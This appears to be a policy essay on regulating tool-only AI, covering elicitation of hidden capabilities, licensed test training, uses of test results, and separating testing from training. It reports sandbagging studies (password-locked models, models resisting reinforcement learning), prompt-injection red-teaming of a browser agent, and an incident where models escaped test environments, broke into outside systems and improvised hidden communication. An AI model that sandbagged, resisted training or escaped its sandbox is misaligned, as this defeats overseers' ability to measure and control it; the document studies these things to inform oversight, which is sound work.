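Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some ability, and a blue team had to identify those two. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on security exercises with tools, and did its best on those if the tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. To distract the blue team, the red team gave two of the three honest models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. The third honest model was a small one padded to look larger.

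In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train anything. It correctly classified one of the five models. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models. For each task, it trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model succeeding. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team confidently identified it. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But it ran out of time before training on the security exercises, and it withdrew its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. Its final score was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those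 exercises by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

Demonstrations from other tasks worked on Cedar, which hid its ability broadly, but not on Oak. Training the models not to refuse worked on neither. If a supposed tool hides only its agentic skill, then, a tester may need demonstrations of agentic tasks to bring it out, and those usually come from another agent's successful runs. The update rule forbids that training without a licence. (A person could write a demonstration by hand, which the rule as worded would overlook. A drafter should cover those too, or a developer could hire people to write thousands.)

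Training also raised some honest models' scores. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and several learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly because their opponent always made the same moves. Even for Oak, the password recovered only 13 points, so the other 22 or so probably did not come from ability it had been hiding. An inspector who sees a score rise after training cannot conclude that the developer hid something. Giving a trusted model the same training and comparing the gains helps, though models in the contest responded differently to training.

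The blue team added to the problem by training for many passes and keeping the one with the largest gain on the evaluation. Suppose a model's true success rate stays at 50% and a tester scores ten checkpoints, each on a different set of 100 tasks. The best of the ten scores will average about 58% by luck alone. The tester should use one set of tasks to pick the checkpoint and report its score on another, as Wallace and colleagues did in their cybersecurity tests.

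A model might also resist training. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a task if every run fails, so it can block the training by never trying the approach that works. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that do this. One, based on an open model with 14 billion parameters, passed about 65% of tests on a set of programming tasks, but only 20% when the code contained a line associated with safety evaluations. Reinforcement learning barely changed the second figure. Another model hid its knowledge of biology by searching the web for vague terms. Its accuracy fell further in contexts it took for evaluations, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

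Imitation worked where reinforcement learning had failed. After about 100 training steps on good solutions from a smaller model, the programming model performed as well with the suspicious line as without it. The biology model recovered from 80% to 98% accuracy in ten steps. A test that relies on reinforcement learning alone can therefore miss a hidden ability, even with a large budget. Jang and colleagues warn that good examples may not exist for the abilities evaluators worry about most. They had also trained their models to resist, and models that came to resist on their own might behave differently. But they found that leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training.

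Newer methods may reduce the need for training. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjust part of a model's internal activity while it runs, moving it toward the value it has when the model answers honestly. On eleven models with hidden abilities, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so the update rule would not require a licence. But the adjustment depends on how the model came to sandbag, which an inspector may not know. As of November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still described fine-tuning on correct examples as the most widely adopted approach.

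Even a perfect method of this kind would only recover what a model can already do. It could not show what a customer might add with a month of further training, which Wallace and colleagues tried to find out.

### What European rules ask of testers

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, already gives developers who sign it a reason to train models for tests. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Its examples of elicitation include fine-tuning, prompts, tools and extra computation during the test. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and match the tools and harness that real users are expected to have. Signatories that rely on safeguards must also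 test them under attack, and the code lists fine-tuning attacks as an example.

This does not make fine-tuning compulsory in every test. Signing the code is also voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. But if likely misusers can fine-tune a model, a signatory that never does so will struggle to argue that it has matched them.

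The code's definition of elicitation would cause trouble in a tool-only law. It covers "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" for the purpose of accurate measurement. The AI Act's recital on training computation also uses "enhance" for training. A law that simply banned enhancing a model's agentic capabilities would therefore ban elicitation along with training. To avoid this, a drafter would have to specify what happens to the enhanced copy.

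### Training the attacker and training the target

Red teams also train models to find weaknesses in other AI systems. OpenAI's browser agent, Atlas, can read a user's email and act on websites, so an attacker who hides instructions in a message may be able to take control of it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train an attacker that finds such weaknesses. The attacker tries attacks on a simulated copy of the browser agent and revises them based on its responses. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, using some strategies that human testers had not found.

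At this stage the training improves the attacker, and the target can stay frozen. OpenAI then uses adversarial training, which trains the browser agent on the attacks that succeeded. By December 2025 all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained this way.

The company later combined the two. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned alongside a group of defending models, with each side adapting to the other. GPT-Red succeeded against an older OpenAI model in 84% of a set of scenarios that were new to it, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest benchmark for direct attacks, the resulting model had a sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on it succeeded.

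A tool-only regime can accommodate attacker training more easily than adversarial training. Attacker training produces a capable agent, but nobody needs to sell it, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. Adversarial training does not fit an exception for tests because its purpose is to change the model that customers receive.

Training a model to resist attacks may also make it a better agent. OpenAI rewarded defenders both for resisting attacks and for completing their original tasks, because a model that does nothing is easy to protect but useless. The company reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, but GPT-5.6 was already an agent. A tool model rewarded for finishing long tasks under attack could learn how to finish long tasks. Its developer could avoid most of this risk by training on single-step work, such as summarising an email that contains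 a planted instruction. Those exercises are not agentic runs, so the update rule would allow them without a licence.

### A licence to train for a test

A licensed exception could allow training done for a test, on five conditions. The regulator would have to approve the test in advance and cap the amount of training. The tester would have to work on a copy of the model kept separate from all others, delete that copy afterwards and prove the deletion, and keep the copy's weights and transcripts from reaching any other model.

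A licence application would state the question and the least training needed to answer it. To find out whether a model hides agentic skill, a tester should start by changing its prompts and internal activity, which needs no licence, and then try training it on a few demonstrations. Reinforcement learning would need a stronger justification. The tester would also declare the training tasks, the held-out tasks for the final score, and the number of runs.

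The cap is the hardest condition to set because these tests differ so much in size. By the Commission's formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on one 5,000-token demonstration, repeated 50 times, takes about 10^17 operations. That is some 50,000 times less than the earlier example's agentic training run of 5 × 10^21 operations. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could use far more. At two dollars per hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, enough for roughly 140 of those agentic training runs. A cap sized for small tests would therefore rule out testing a realistic worst case, while one high enough to match a rich attacker would also allow a serious attempt to build an agent.

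The regulator could cap the training used in the test according to how the developer plans to release the model. If customers can only send the model prompts, they cannot train it, so the test mainly needs to check whether the model is hiding capabilities. A cap of around 10^18 operations would leave room to train it on several demonstrations. If the developer also lets customers fine-tune the model on its own servers, as Thinking Machines does, the cap could match what the service allows. Only a plan to publish the weights would justify a budget like the imagined attacker's. But a thief can train a stolen model regardless of how the developer planned to release it, so the regulator might want a larger test for models with weak security.

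Trained attackers need a separate compute budget. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). A regulator might refuse that much computation and accept weaker attackers. There is some reason to do so for a tool that only answers questions, since it offers less to hijack than a browser agent with access to a user's email.

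The remaining conditions have partial precedents. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss for testing and kept them in-house. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to keeping a registry of every device and location where they store a model's parameters, which would include test copies. They also commit not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. A tool-only regime would have to extend that protection to the developer's own tests, because the developer's training team has the most use for the transcripts.

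Deletion is harder to prove than storage because no one can show that a file has no copies anywhere. A tester could keep the copy encrypted and destroy the key in front of an inspector. This would make any stolen encrypted file useless, but it wouldn't affect an unencrypted copy made while the model was running. Deletion also destroys the evidence if someone disputes the result, so the tester might have to keep the key until the time for an appeal has passed. Deleting an attacker that the red team needs again next month would also be wasteful, so a licence could let a named holder keep it for a fixed series of tests.

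Critics of such a licence could fairly say that it permits the act the regime exists to forbid. During the test, a capable agent exists that could leak or be stolen. The developer's engineers also learn more about making agents, and they keep that knowledge even if the developer is ordered to delete the agent. The exception also makes inspection harder, because inspectors can no longer treat every connection between an agentic environment and a trainer as a violation. They have to check whether the connection belongs to an approved test and whether the tester stayed within the cap.

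The argument for the licence is that regulators cannot otherwise know what the tools they permit can do. The blue team that was not allowed to train recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the two models that were deceiving it. A regulator limited to frozen tests could make the same mistake with a supposed tool. It could avoid this by assuming the worst and keeping every general model off the market, but that would leave very few permitted tools.

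That argument supports a narrower licence than its defenders might want. In these studies, a few demonstrations or a short period of imitation training brought out most of the hidden ability, and some of it appeared with no change to the weights. A regulator could routinely approve such tests, with a small cap on the amount of training. Large-scale reinforcement learning on agentic tasks would be reserved for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because an attacker who downloaded the weights could run the same training without a cap, and nobody could make him delete the result. If the regulator thought this test too dangerous to run, it could refuse the release.

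## How test results can improve a model afterwards

A licence of this kind covers training that a developer does for the sake of a test. A test with frozen weights needs no licence, but a developer can later use its scores and transcripts to build a more capable agent. Researchers have published four ways of doing this: fine-tuning a model on the transcripts, choosing among versions of a model by score, combining random changes to the weights according to their scores, and rewriting the agent's prompts and notes. Only fine-tuning needs gradients, which show how to change each weight to make a given output more likely.

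### Fine-tuning on stored transcripts

A developer can run a model on many tasks, discard the failed runs and fine-tune on the rest. Researchers call this rejection sampling, or expert iteration when they repeat the cycle with the improved model.

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on its own successful runs before any reinforcement learning. They ran the open model Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each of 7,249 coding tasks and kept the 6,548 transcripts of runs that passed, about 9% of the total. Fine-tuning once on these transcripts raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. Fine-tuning therefore accounted for about a third of the total gain. The original model's main fault was badly formatted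 commands, which this kind of fine-tuning fixes easily, so a model that already used its tools well might gain less.

The transcripts can also improve a different model. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran the large model Kimi K3 on long programming tasks and kept 40,820 passing transcripts. They fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on these transcripts, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Both steps used Harbor, a framework that many developers use to evaluate agents. Qwen's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 43.8% to 77.5%, but the paper reports only the combined gain from the two steps. Kimi K3's weights never changed, so a rule that protected only the tested model would not cover this transfer.

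Passing results through a second model can also obscure how the final model learned. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes training a model by reinforcement learning and then having it write about a million filtered examples of reasoning. The developers returned to the checkpoint from before that training and fine-tuned it on the examples. They then did another round of reinforcement learning, but a developer who stopped before that round would have a model whose weights had been trained only to imitate text. An inspector would have to trace the examples back to the model that wrote them to find the earlier reinforcement learning.

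A rule that covered only successful transcripts would be too narrow, because failed runs can also improve a model. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning on passing runs alone improved success on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4%. The improvement was 3.7% when they added failed runs and had another model mark the mistaken steps so that training would not reinforce them. They compared the method with ordinary rejection sampling, not with reinforcement learning. *FailForge* (2026) makes training data even from tasks on which every attempt failed, which would provide no learning signal under GRPO.

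Fine-tuning on transcripts leaves behind the stored transcripts, the filter used to select from them, the training set and a record of the fine-tuning job. If one company runs the agent and another does the fine-tuning, each has only part of this evidence.

### Choosing among versions by score

Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a tool model from different stages of lawful training, and their true success rates on agentic tasks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of twenty draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the test measured every rate exactly, choosing the best version would gain about 3.7 points on average over choosing one at random.

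With real scores, part of the winner's lead is luck. If the errors in the scores are independent, the expected gain is

gain = m × s² ÷ √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true rates, e is the standard error of each score, and m is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws. At success rates near 50%, e is about 2.2 points for a test of 500 tasks and 7.1 points for 50 tasks.

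| Versions compared | Gain with exact scores | Gain with 500 tasks | Gain with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 2.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | 7.4 points | 4.9 points | 2.0 points |

Small tests are common during training because they are quick. Golubev and colleagues, for example, scored intermediate checkpoints on 50 tasks. If twenty versions were compared on 50 tasks, the highest-scoring one would appear almost 14 points better than average but would really be about one point better.

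The row for 5,000 versions matches a number researchers have used. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to a finished model's weights to make thousands of slightly different copies. Their method, RandOpt, scores each copy on a small set of problems, keeps the best (usually 50), and combines their answers by vote. It computes no gradients and doesn't update the weights in sequence. It works because many small random changes to a large pretrained model improve it at some task, and the share of useful changes grows with the model's size.

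At equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat GRPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. But RandOpt had the advantage of voting, while the GRPO models answered only once. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model reached 70% with 2,000 copies and 50 votes. GRPO reached about 79% when its model also voted over 50 answers. A single RandOpt copy did much worse than the group. Much of the improvement also came from formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 points came from giving answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving new problems. The tasks covered mathematics, short programs, writing and chemistry, so the study does not show that random copies make good long-running agents.

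Gan and Isola also fine-tuned a single model on the answers of the best 50 copies. On the school mathematics problems, this raised the score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the voting group. The fine-tuning took about 2% as much computation as the original search.

The update rule proposed earlier would let a developer choose once between checkpoints, and RandOpt technically makes only one choice, so the rule would permit it. A drafter could close this gap by capping the number of versions compared and excluding versions made only for comparison. The cap alone wouldn't limit the gain, because a developer could make the versions differ more. A drafter might also treat developers differently if they release the version with the lowest agentic score, since that makes the tool more passive, which the regime should encourage.

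Choosing a checkpoint by its test score doesn't change its weights, so an inspector can't detect the choice from the weights. The inspector would need the list of versions, their scores and the record of the release decision.

### Evolution strategies

RandOpt keeps the best copies and discards the others. Evolution strategies instead use the scores of all the copies to compute one change to the weights, a difference that *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) sets out. The software makes N copies of the current weights θ, adds different random noise σε to each copy, and gives every copy tasks to attempt. Each copy receives a score R. The software then computes

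θ(new) = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here σ sets the size of the noise, α sets the step size, and Zᵢ is the score of copy i, normalised against the other copies' scores by the same formula as GRPO's advantage. The sum adds the noise from copies that scored above average and subtracts the noise from those below. GRPO uses its normalised scores to adjust the probability of each token through gradients, whereas evolution strategies multiply theirs by the noise, so the software doesn't have to calculate how each token's probability depends on the weights.

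*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per step. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 31.2% to 66.8%, while two versions of GRPO reached 52.8% and 54.2%.

Later comparisons were less favourable to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, evolution strategies reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. Qiu and colleagues had reported at most 14.8% for GRPO with that model and task, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the lead they found for evolution strategies. In most of Abdi and colleagues' other comparisons, evolution strategies trailed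 GRPO by a few points or less, but on Countdown a small Llama model reached only 15.2% with evolution strategies, against 37.6% with GRPO.

They also found that evolution strategies moved the weights about a thousand times farther than GRPO did, and that the model lost some of its previous abilities. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, measured weight changes 41 to 44 times larger than under GRPO but found that the models generally kept their other abilities. They attribute the losses in the earlier study to overfitting on a small training set. With the same amount of computation, GRPO improved accuracy on single answers more, while evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the single-answer score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 47.7% to 52.9%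 with GRPO and to 49.9% with evolution strategies. With 32 attempts, its score rose from 77.4% to 78.0% with GRPO and to 78.9% with evolution strategies.

The results on agents matter most for a tool-only regime. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train Qwen3.5-4B to solve Sudoku puzzles by filling at most one cell per turn. On puzzles needing at least 15 turns, its success rate rose from 10.4% to 53.1%, compared with 40.6% for the better of two set-ups using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. That is 17 of 32 puzzles against 13, averaged over three evaluations. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on puzzles needing 5 or 10 turns. Zheng and colleagues argue that evolution strategies suit long tasks because they credit the final score to one change in the weights, whereas reinforcement learning must spread the credit over every action.

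They also trained the larger Qwen3.5-27B on WebArena-Lite, in which an agent completes tasks on websites. Its success rate rose from 29.5% to 36.2%. They had no reinforcement-learning baseline, because updating all the model's weights that way was impractical on their four chips. Evolution strategies need only as much chip memory as running the model. In the Sudoku experiment, they used 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 58.9 for GRPO. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this advantage grows with the length of a run, because gradient methods must hold intermediate results for the whole transcript.

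Researchers are still making the method more efficient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which replaces the full noise with a compressed form. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) halved the number of evaluations EGGROLL needs for each random direction and tested the result in fourteen settings, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the same amount of time, the new version did better in eleven of them and significantly worse in none.

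The records look much like those of repeated testing. The software doesn't have to store the noise, because it can regenerate it from a random seed, which is a single number. Anyone with the starting weights, seeds, scores and settings could recompute the trained model. For 500 steps with 30 copies, the 15,000 seeds and 15,000 scores fit in a file of a few hundred kilobytes. An inspector would find no gradients, but the model's weights would have changed between batches of scores.

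### Rewriting prompts and notes

A developer can also improve an agent without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs an agent on a few tasks and gives a language model the transcripts and the grader's comments. That model diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt, which GEPA keeps if the scores improve. Later revisions start from several prompts, each the best on at least one task, so the search is less likely to get stuck on a single idea.

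On six tasks, including answering questions from several documents and following detailed instructions, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B by 9.6 points. GRPO raised it by 3.7 points and used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38.0% to GEPA's 32.0%. The prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3-8B also raised the average score of another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, by 9.0 points. Deleting a prompt restores the original agent but doesn't remove copies that people already use with other models.

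*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, borrows the group comparison from GRPO. A model attempts each of 100 problems five times, compares its successes with its failures, and writes short lessons about what worked. After each of three rounds, the software adds these lessons to the prompt. With a tool for running code, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus improved from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, for about $18. On questions that required browsing websites, it improved from 63.2% to 67.8%.

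Those scores were higher than those of 32-billion-parameter models whose reinforcement learning had cost $10,000 or more. But DeepSeek was a much stronger model and had already beaten them on AIME 2025 without notes, so the experiment doesn't show that notes work better than reinforcement learning on the same model. It also showed that the notes depended on test results, because DeepSeek's score fell slightly, to 67.3%, when it wrote lessons without attempting the problems. Notes don't help every model. On a subset of the browsing questions, the weaker QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5%.

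Methods from 2026 revise the harness as well as the prompt. In a text classification task, *Meta-Harness* (2026) reached a median accuracy of 50.0%, compared with 32.6% for GEPA. Most of its advantage came from giving full transcripts, instead of scores or summaries, to the model that rewrites the harness. *TTHE* (2026) revises a harness using transcripts but no information about which final answers were correct, so a rule that controlled only scores would not cover it.

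The gains from changing the harness vary with the task. On 112 held-out scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports 58.6% with its revised harness and 51.5% with the default one, while GEPA and Meta-Harness gave no improvement. *WHALE* (2026) compares harness changes with weight updates. On questions that required searching for information, harness changes matched the best accuracy from weight updates while using about 6% as many runs. On mathematics, harness changes reached only 0.42%, compared with 15.42% for weight updates.

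On the WebArena-Lite tasks, Zheng and colleagues also tested Trace2Skill, a method that turns transcripts into written instructions. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 29.5% to 33.9% without changing the model's weights, about two thirds of the gain from evolution strategies. Combining the two methods gave 36.4%, only slightly more than evolution strategies alone.

The evidence for this route is the successive versions of prompts, notes and harness code, which a person can read, unlike a change to billions of weights. A developer could still move the improvement into the weights later by running the agent with its better prompt and fine-tuning the model on the successful transcripts.

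### What each ban would catch

A ban on gradient updates that use agentic results would cover fine-tuning on transcripts, as long as it applied to every model, not only the one tested. It would miss evolution strategies, even though they change the weights in response to scores, as reinforcement learning does. MIRI's treaty definition avoids this gap because it is not limited to gradients.

| Use of the results | Ban on gradient updates | Ban on any weight change that uses results | Ban on any use of results |
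|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on transcripts | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Choosing among existing checkpoints | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Keeping the best random copies | Misses | Misses, unless the developer then distils them | Catches |
| Evolution strategies | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Rewriting prompts or the harness | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| An engineer fixing a bug found in a transcript | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

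The last row shows that a total ban would prohibit ordinary debugging as well as the repairs to training data discussed earlier. Under such a ban, an engineer could not change the harness to accept Qwen2.5-72B's badly formatted commands, or correct a grader that rejected good answers if the corrected scores later helped someone improve the agent.

The exception for human lessons would have limited use here, because an engineer who asks a coding model to read failed runs and suggest a fix is doing one round of what Meta-Harness does automatically. The regulator could limit the number of automated rounds, but testers need those rounds for elicitation, and a ban on learning from the first test would make the second test understate what the model can do.

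It would be more practical to let testers revise prompts and harnesses freely and to restrict what can be used outside the test. The developer could keep the optimised files with the test records, and the regime could forbid releasing them with the model or training on their transcripts. The ban on weight changes would then apply however the changes were calculated, and a separate rule would limit how many versions a developer may compare before release.

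## Who may hold the environment, the weights and the transcripts

A ban on training with agentic results is easier to enforce if the results never reach the people who train models. A developer that keeps its tasks, weights and transcripts in one place needs only a trainer to do agentic training, and it probably has one. A regulator could take the developer's word that it will not combine them, or require it to give up access to some of them.

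Choosing who holds what is harder when the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the "mutual privacy problem". Developers protect their weights because they are expensive to produce and dangerous if they leak. Evaluators keep their tasks private because if a model trained on them, its score would be a poor guide to its ability on other tasks.

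The arrangements below run from the lightest to the strictest.

| Arrangement | Who sees the tasks and transcripts | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written promise | The developer | Nothing physically | Every reuse of the results |
| Separate clusters | The developer's testing staff | Automatic return of results to the trainer | Deliberate copying; services that both clusters can reach |
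| Read-only weight service | The developer | Rapid return of changed weights to the runs | Training elsewhere on the transcripts |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, and the developer if the model runs on its servers | Return of the hidden tests and, if the evaluator runs the model, the transcripts | Choosing between many versions by score |
| Sealed facility | The evaluator, if both sides agree | Return of anything except an agreed report | Training on other tasks at other sites |

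### A promise not to train

In the least restrictive arrangement, the developer runs its own tests, keeps the results and promises in writing not to train on them. It keeps all the data it needs to understand a failure. The promise allows a regulator to punish a breach and gives an engineer grounds to refuse an order to train on the results, but no technical barrier restricts where the data can go.

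The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, with money from OpenAI, and needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch AI announced the partnership around the launch of OpenAI's o3, which scored just over 25% on the problems, but did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them all, and has the statements and solutions for all except a holdout set of 50. OpenAI would get only the statements for those 50.

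Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, called the limit on training a "verbal agreement" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). He also said that OpenAI had not seen the holdout set and that the set was a means of checking models independently. According to its own account, Epoch AI was still finalising the set. It did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreement. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, but in its account it mentioned neither the verbal agreement nor a plan to put it in writing.

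A holdout set can reveal that a developer broke a promise not to train on the solutions, because a model trained on the other solutions should do worse on the hidden problems. But 50 hidden problems are too few to detect a modest gain from such training. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, the standard error is about 6 percentage points on the 50 problems and 3 on the other 250, so a gap of up to 13 points could be chance. A developer that gained ten points by training on the solutions would probably go undetected. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems, not agentic tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

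A regulator can ask for specific assurances rather than a general promise. When METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR (2025) reports that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Under a tool-only regime, a regulator could ask where each set of transcripts is and which training jobs can read it. A false answer would then be an offence in itself.

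### Separate clusters for testing and training

A stricter regulator could require developers to test and train on separate clusters, with separate accounts and storage. Weights would pass from the training cluster to the testing cluster, and only a written report would go back. No account with permission to read test transcripts could write to the trainer's data store.

This blocks the automatic loop of reinforcement learning and the casual reuse of old transcripts. The testing staff still read everything, so the developer can find out why a run failed. The arrangement is less convenient and needs more hardware. For example, Prime Intellect's published job trains and evaluates a model on the same six machines, so it would need a second set.

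OpenAI, by contrast, used one container service to provide isolated environments for both training and evaluation workloads. It described this arrangement in its August 2026 report on an incident the previous month, when its models got out of their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An inspector who found agents running on that service could not have told from the service alone whether they were being trained or evaluated.

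Behaviour also carried over from training into the evaluations. During training, some agents used their surroundings in ways OpenAI had not intended, or improvised ways to exchange information with other agents, and training rewarded some of those runs. In a later review, OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common over one of the training runs behind the model that drove the incident.

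Separate clusters would not have stopped the weights from carrying behaviour from training to testing, because the weights have to be moved there to be tested. But they would close a less obvious path from testing to training. If agents in tests and agents in training can reach the same supporting service, one agent can leave information there that another picks up, so test material could enter a training run without an engineer copying a file. An inspector would have to check every service that both clusters can still reach, as well as the places where the developer stores transcripts.

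OpenAI's planned repairs would only partly help such an inspector. The company is tightening isolation based on how risky a workload is, not on whether it is a test or a training run. But it is also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type. Those tools need labels that identify which workloads are evaluations, and a regulator could ask to see those labels.

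### A service that loads weights but cannot change them

Reinforcement learning requires sending updated weights back to the machines that produce the runs. A testing service could block this step by loading only registered weights and providing no way to change them. Before loading a checkpoint, the service would compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and record it in a log for the inspector. The hash would also have to cover any small add-on files that modify a model as it loads.

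The service could also keep each checkpoint in place for a minimum time. With a one-day minimum, reinforcement learning with 1,000 updates would take almost three years. Evolution strategies with 500 steps and 30 copies per step would put 15,000 sets of weights in the log. A developer that tested a tool model at 250 checkpoints would register 250 sets and could load several side by side to save time.

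The developer keeps its transcripts under this arrangement, so it loses little except speed. But it can also move the transcripts to another cluster and fine-tune a model on the successful ones, so the service works best when combined with separate storage. The service should still let testers adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, since this doesn't change the weights. A licensed test that trains a copy of the model would have to run on other machines.

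Outside testers already have something similar when they use a model through an API, a network address that accepts prompts and returns replies. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, while OpenAI kept the weights. A tester with this kind of access cannot alter the model, but must trust the developer about which weights produce the replies.

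### An outside evaluator that returns only scores

A regime could give the tasks, the harness and the grader to an outside evaluator, which would run the tests and send the developer only a score. The developer would then have no transcripts for its model to imitate and no grader to use as a reward.

This protection is much weaker if the model stays on the developer's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that testing through an API exposes the evaluator's prompts to the developer in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts reduce the risk, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer to honor them. In an agentic run, the harness also sends the model the output of every command, so by the end the developer's servers have received nearly the whole transcript. The servers don't receive the hidden tests, but the developer could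 have a language model judge which attempts succeeded and train on those.

The evaluator avoids this by running the model itself, which is easy when the weights are public. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on rented chips. CAISI included PortBench, its own unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in other languages. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months.

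Private tasks can reveal that a developer has trained on public ones, but CAISI's figures show how hard that is to establish. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, a fall of 30 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell by 32 points, from 73% to 41%, while the stronger GPT-5.5 fell by only three, so PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models.

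Evaluators rarely get the weights of closed models. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

It can also be hard to know whether a task is still private. METR labels the tasks in HCAST, its collection of software tasks, by how much of each is public. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that even "fully_private" means private as far as anyone knows, since a contributor may have reused an idea elsewhere. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

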